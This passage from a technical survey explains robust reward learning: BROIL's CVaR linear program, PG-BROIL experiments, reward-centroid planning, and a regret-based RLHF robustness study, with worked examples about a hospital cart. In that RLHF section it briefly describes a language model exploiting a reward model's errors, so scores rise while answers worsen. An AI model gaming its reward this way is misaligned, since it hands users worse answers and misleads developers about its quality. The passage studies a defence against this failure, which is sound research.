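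An older measure, value at risk, is the return at the edge of the tail. It ignores how bad the outcomes beyond that edge are, and finding the policy that maximises it is NP-hard. CVaR is easier because of a standard identity. If xᵢ is the policy's return under reward i, which has probability pᵢ, then

CVaR = max over σ of ( σ − Σ pᵢ max(0, σ − xᵢ) / (1 − α) )

The best σ lies at the edge of the tail, and the sum measures how far the tail falls below it. BROIL is therefore a linear program:

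maximise λ Σ pᵢxᵢ + (1 − λ)( σ − Σ pᵢzᵢ / (1 − α) ), subject to
xᵢ = rᵢ·u, zᵢ ≥ σ − xᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every sample i
u ≥ 0 and the flow constraints

Each zᵢ is the amount by which xᵢ falls short of σ. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop, not counting the time to sample the posterior.

In a second version, xᵢ is the policy's return minus the expert's estimated return under the same reward, which is the negative of regret against the expert. This version relies on the estimated feature totals, so off-policy data can distort it as they distort LPAL.

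### Five sampled rewards

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, describe a robot that can cross an area of uncertain ground, such as grass that might hide mud or holes. Crossing has five possible effects, b:

| Effect b | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Suppose the hospital cart faces such a patch. Crossing changes its return by b, and going round leaves it unchanged. (The paper's text treats b as a bonus, although its reward formula subtracts it.) The mean of b is 5, so crossing is worthwhile on average.

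If the cart crosses with probability x, its mean return is 5x. With α = 0.9, the tail contains the two worst effects, whose average is (0.05 × −500 + 0.05 × −40)/0.1 = −270. The linear program gives the same answer for x = 1: with σ = 0, the shortfalls are 500 and 40, and 0 − 27/0.1 = −270. The objective is

( 5λ − 270(1 − λ) ) x

so the cart always crosses if λ is above about 0.98 and never crosses if it is below. Value at risk would be 0 whether the cart crossed or not, which hides the danger entirely. The answer for other values of α is:

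| α | Share of probability in the tail | Tail average if the cart crosses | Crosses if λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5 | any λ |
| 0.5 | 50% | −38 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 20% | −135 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 10% | −270 | 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 5% | −500 | 0.99 |

BROIL doesn't hedge here because going round is safe under every reward. Minimising worst-case regret against the best policy would make the cart cross one time in eleven, which limits the regret to about 45 whether b is −500 or 50.

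In the two-exit problem neither exit is safe, and ROIL tosses a coin even if the designer is 99% sure that the plus state is the good one. BROIL can use that confidence. If the learner always takes the exit to the plus state, the worst 5% of its outcomes consists of a 1% chance of −9 and a 4% chance of 9, which average 5.4. The coin toss averages 0, so BROIL with α = 0.95 always takes the exit to the plus state, even with λ = 0. With α = 0.99 the tail contains only the unfavourable reward, and BROIL tosses a coin if λ is below about 0.5.

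### What the BROIL experiments found

The first experiment had no demonstrations. A factory must decide when to replace parts in ageing machines, and the cost of doing nothing is usually low but occasionally very high. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 rewards from a prior and set α to 0.99. With λ = 1 the policy never replaced parts, while with λ = 0 it always replaced them in the oldest of four states and sometimes in the two before it. The cautious policies had slightly lower mean returns but much better returns in the tail.

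The second used one demonstration on a small grid with red and white cells. The demonstrator kept to white cells on the way to the exit. The demonstration didn't cover the top right corner, where the shortest way out crosses red cells. With 2,000 posterior samples and α = 0.95, the policy planned for the mean reward took this shortcut. The policy from the version of BROIL that measures return relative to the demonstrator's avoided red cells when λ was small.

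The version that uses plain return took a shortcut through red even with λ = 0. Some sampled rewards also penalise white cells heavily, so every long route has a low return under them. These rewards make up the tail, and the learner raises the tail average most by leaving quickly. Subtracting the demonstrator's return largely removes this effect, because the demonstrator walked on white cells too. Like maximin, a rule based on the lowest returns gives most weight to rewards under which every policy does badly.

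BROIL did better than LPAL and MaxEnt on both the mean and the tail. But Brown and colleagues scored all the methods on the same posterior samples they had used to optimise BROIL's policies, so no other policy could have beaten its best solutions on both measures. The comparison measures the size of BROIL's advantage but doesn't test whether the posterior was accurate.

Javed and colleagues extended BROIL to continuous states and unknown dynamics, where the linear program doesn't apply. Their method, PG-BROIL, improves a policy gradually from trial runs and scores each run under every sampled reward, so it needs no extra experience. Each update gives more weight to the rewards in the current policy's tail. With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.9, a reward in the tail counts eleven times as much as an equally probable one outside it.

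They tested it on tasks where the learner saw only three or five pairs of demonstrations, each with a label for the better one. The natural comparison is Bayesian REX, which infers the same kind of posterior but plans for its mean:

| Task | Measure | Mean reward | PG-BROIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubbish-collecting robot | pieces collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Rubbish-collecting robot | steps in the forbidden area | 1.2 | 0.1 |
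| Robot arm | steps in the uncertain area | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Robot arm | steps at the target | 94.5 | 102.0 |

In an Atari boxing game, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, while none of the five other methods scored above 1.7.

The robot arm is the most relevant case. No demonstration had entered the uncertain area, so its weight in the posterior ranged from −1 to 1. The mean happened to be positive, and the planner that used it often entered the area.

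The rubbish robot and boxing game results use the best λ, which a designer could not identify without knowing the true reward. The reported results used λ = 0.8 for the rubbish robot, 0.3 for boxing and 0.15 for the arm, so they suggest no obvious default. Training also became unstable near λ = 0. In a navigation test, the policy trained with λ = 0 had a lower mean and a worse tail than the one trained with λ = 0.2.

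### Planning with the average reward

In January 2025, Lazzati and Metelli proposed minimising the worst-case loss over the feasible reward set. By September they had switched to an average, in work on reward centroids that they published in May 2026. The learner in this work knows how the expert acts in every state the expert visits, and must act in a different environment, possibly under a cost constraint.

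Lazzati and Metelli divide existing methods into three groups. Best-case methods pick any reward that fits the expert's behaviour and plan as if it were the true reward. Worst-case methods minimise the largest regret over all such rewards, and average methods minimise the mean regret under some weighting of them. All three use the best policy for each reward as the benchmark.

They consider best-case methods too optimistic and raise three objections to worst-case ones: the policy can be too conservative, the limit on the rewards is arbitrary, and the adversary's problem is generally hard to solve. The first two objections apply to basic ROIL, but the third does not because its reward set has few corners.

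An average is much easier to optimise. Each regret is measured against the best return available under that reward, which doesn't depend on what the learner does. Minimising the average regret therefore means maximising r̄·u, where r̄ is the weighted average (centroid) of the rewards. Maximising the average return leads to the same policy. Without a cost limit, the learner solves one ordinary decision process, and some deterministic policy is always optimal, so there is no need to hedge.

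The weights are hard to choose. Even giving equal weight to every reward with values between −1 and 1 favours some policies over others. Suppose the cart can stay in a ward and earn r₁ per step, or move permanently to a storeroom, where it chooses between two tasks that earn r₂ and r₃ per step. If γ is close to 1, the reward for the move itself hardly matters. Under this prior, each of the three rewards is equally likely to be the highest, so the expert goes to the storeroom two times out of three.

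The cart either stays or leaves, and in both cases the policy also specifies a preferred task in the storeroom, so there are four deterministic policies. The two that stay have probability 1/6 each, and the two that leave have 1/3 each. Lazzati and Metelli find the 1/6 by computing a volume in the space of rewards, and they argue that an uninformative prior should give every policy 1/4.

This bias isn't clearly a mistake, because a porter with two possible reasons to visit the storeroom may well be more likely to go there. Making all policies equally likely is an assumption too, and it ties the prior on the porter's preferences to the layout of the building. Lazzati and Metelli treat their prior as a mathematical tool and don't claim that the expert's reward comes from it. They also show that it may not treat policies equally in the new environment.

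Their prior is uniform over a set of rewards with limits on the best achievable return and on how much worse than the best any action can be. Its centroid for an optimal expert has a very simple form after rescaling:

- 1 for the action the expert takes in a state
- 0 for every other action in that state
- 1/A for each of the A actions in a state with no demonstration

Estimating it only requires seeing every state the expert visits. If there are 50 such states and the rarest appears in a tenth of the runs, about 70 sufficiently long runs are enough to see them all with 95% confidence.

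In the two-exit problem, where all the examples come from the plus state, the centroid gives 1 per step for repeating the demonstrated action there and 1/2 per step in the minus state. Going to the plus state is worth 9 and going to the minus state 4.5, so the learner always picks the correct exit. However, it does so because the plus state lets it repeat a demonstrated action. If the teacher had given demonstrations in the minus state instead, the learner would have gone there.

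The simulations show the same tendency. On a 10 × 10 grid, an expert moved right for a few steps and stopped. In the learner's environment, the arrow actions worked in reverse. Planning with the centroid led the learner to try to repeat the expert's actions in the same squares, and the resulting policy closely resembled one designed to match the expert's occupancy frequency. The main difference was that the centroid weights all the expert's states equally, while occupancy matching gives more weight to the ones the expert visited most.

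Repeating the expert's actions makes sense if the expert valued the actions themselves, but if the expert wanted to reach a particular square, pressing the same arrow with the controls reversed leads the wrong way. The centroid can't separate these explanations, because it assigns each state-action pair its own unrelated reward. For the same reason, it couldn't apply the porter's dislike of crowds at a new junction. The simulation results include no returns and no worst-case method, so they show how the centroid policy behaves, but not that it performs better. The method is also limited to finite sets of states and actions.

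### A rare candidate with a high cost

An average offers no special protection against an unlikely reward under which the plan would do very badly. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) notes that maximising expected reward is the same as planning with the mean reward, which discards all information about the uncertainty. If the cart maximised the average, it would cross the patch of uncertain ground for an average gain of 5, despite a 5% chance of losing 500.

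Repeated runs don't average out this risk, because the effect of crossing is unknown but fixed. If it is −500, the cart loses 500 on every run until someone intervenes. The decision is also very sensitive to a probability that few designers could estimate well. Moving one percentage point of probability from the best outcome to the worst lowers the mean from 5 to −0.5, which makes the cart go round instead of crossing.

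*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example on a grid with one tile of unknown reward. When the learner plans with the posterior mean, it values the route through the tile at 8.0 and the route around it at 5.2, so it goes through. When it subtracts two standard deviations from the mean, the value of going through drops to 2.7, so the learner goes around.

Rare disasters still affect the mean, though. If the worst effect were −5,000 instead of −500, the mean would be −220 and the cart would stay away. Averaging is dangerous when the probabilities are unreliable, or when some losses are unacceptable however unlikely they are. Neither is a serious concern in Brown and colleagues' low-stakes example, a vacuum cleaner facing an unfamiliar floor pattern.

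Like maximin, cautious rules based on return can select a different policy when a constant is added to a reward. BROIL's shortcut through the red cells was an example of this. *Inverse Reward Design* sums up the problem as "Rewards need a reference point," which regret provides.

### Return or regret in language-model training

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares worst-case return with worst-case regret in training a language model. Developers commonly train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it. Past a certain point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, because the language model exploits the reward model's errors.

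For each prompt, Wang and colleagues allow the true scores of the possible answers to differ from the learned ones by a total of at most δ. Let r̂ᵢ be the learned score of answer i and πᵢ the probability of giving it. To minimise the return, an adversary lowers the score of the likeliest answer:

worst-case return = Σ πᵢr̂ᵢ − δ · max πᵢ

To maximise regret against the best policy, the adversary instead raises the score of an answer that the policy gives too rarely:

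worst-case regret = δ + max over i of (r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σ πᵢr̂ᵢ

Suppose three answers have learned scores of 3, 2 and 0, and δ = 2:

| Rule | Probabilities | Worst-case return | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the learned scores | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximise worst-case return | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Minimise worst-case regret | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Maximising worst-case return splits the probability equally between the top two answers even though one scores higher, while minimising regret favours the higher-scoring one. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned ranking is correct, minimising regret does at least as well as maximising worst-case return under the true scores. As δ grows, minimising regret also moves towards choosing uniformly at random.

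A language model has too many possible answers to check them all. The practical algorithm therefore estimates a smoothed version of the maximum from a sample of answers and adds a bonus to their scores. It also increases δ as the model drifts away from its starting point. Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and measured its improvement with a separate reward model. They compared it with two standard training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, the second of which scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. These are the peak values, averaged over five seeds:

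| Method | Peak held-out reward |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, smoothed, with a growing δ | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Worst-case regret, without smoothing | 1.17 |
| Worst-case return | 0.79 |

Both regret versions clearly beat worst-case return. But the unsmoothed version did worse than GRPO and PPO, which don't account for errors in the reward, so regret alone doesn't explain the top score. Wang and colleagues also used the held-out reward model to set the initial δ and tune other settings. The scores also come from a model, and people might judge the answers differently.

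This is evidence for ROIL's choice of regret over return, but it doesn't show how to make ROIL less cautious. In the two-exit problem, basic ROIL's candidates include every reward and its opposite, so minimising worst-case regret and maximising worst-case return both choose each exit half the time. The two rules behave differently only once the evidence favours one exit. If pruning leaves weights from −0.1 to 1, minimising worst-case regret takes the correct exit 91% of the time, while maximising worst-case return still takes it half the time. The learned scores in the language-model study play the same role as pruning, because they indicate which answers are probably better.

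The numerical results don't apply directly to learning from demonstrations. Wang and colleagues' candidates surround one learned reward at a tuned distance, whereas ROIL's depend on the features and ROIL-P's also depend on the expert's behaviour. In their study, each prompt is a separate decision about a whole answer, so no choice affects which prompts come later. The study also doesn't vary the amount of human feedback, the closest equivalent to the number of demonstrations.

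### A hard cut or a small weight

ROIL-P and BROIL both use demonstrations to reduce the influence of some rewards. ROIL-P gives no weight to a reward that fails its test, but any reward that passes, however narrowly, can determine the worst case. BROIL uses a posterior, which lowers a reward's probability gradually.

Suppose the porter chooses between two routes whose returns differ by 0.1, and two candidate rewards disagree about which is better. With β = 10, as in Brown and colleagues' grid, one observed choice multiplies the odds in favour of the reward that agrees with it by e, or about 2.7. A single mistaken choice therefore lowers the odds of the true reward only modestly, and a later correct choice makes up for it. But this tolerance also allows a policy to contradict the demonstration, as the return version of BROIL with λ = 0 did in one state of that grid. ROIL's constraints would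 have prevented this.

With more data, a reward's weight can become so small that the reward is effectively excluded. Ten such choices multiply the odds by about 22,000. The model treats each one as new evidence, even if the porter was repeating a habit at the same junction, so two hundred trips could make a wrong reward look certain. Sampling can also miss rewards. One with a posterior probability of one in a thousand has about a 14% chance of being absent from 2,000 independent draws, and BROIL can't guard against a reward missing from its sample.

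The posterior avoids one weakness of ROIL-P. It depends on the actions in the demonstrated states and not on how often those states appear, so a teacher's choice of states can't count as evidence against the true reward. For the same reason, it can't use the state frequencies when the data are on-policy. In the two-exit problem, both actions in the plus state are equally good under any weight, so examples from there leave the prior unchanged. If the prior is symmetric, BROIL with λ below 1 amounts to a coin toss, as ROIL does.

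A designer could also combine the two approaches by pruning first and then planning with the average of the surviving rewards. With a tolerance of 1.9 in the two-exit problem, the surviving weights run from −0.1 to 1. Their average is positive, so the learner always takes the exit to the plus state. If all surviving weights are equally likely, the regrets against the best policy are:

| Rule after pruning | Average regret | Largest regret among survivors |
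|---|---|---|
| Minimise worst-case regret (ROIL-P) | 0.82 | 1.6 |
| Plan with the average reward | 0.08 | 1.8 |

Averaging cuts the expected regret by nine tenths and raises the worst case only slightly, because pruning has removed the strongly negative weights. If the true weight is −1, which pruning has removed, averaging raises ROIL-P's regret from 16.4 to 18.
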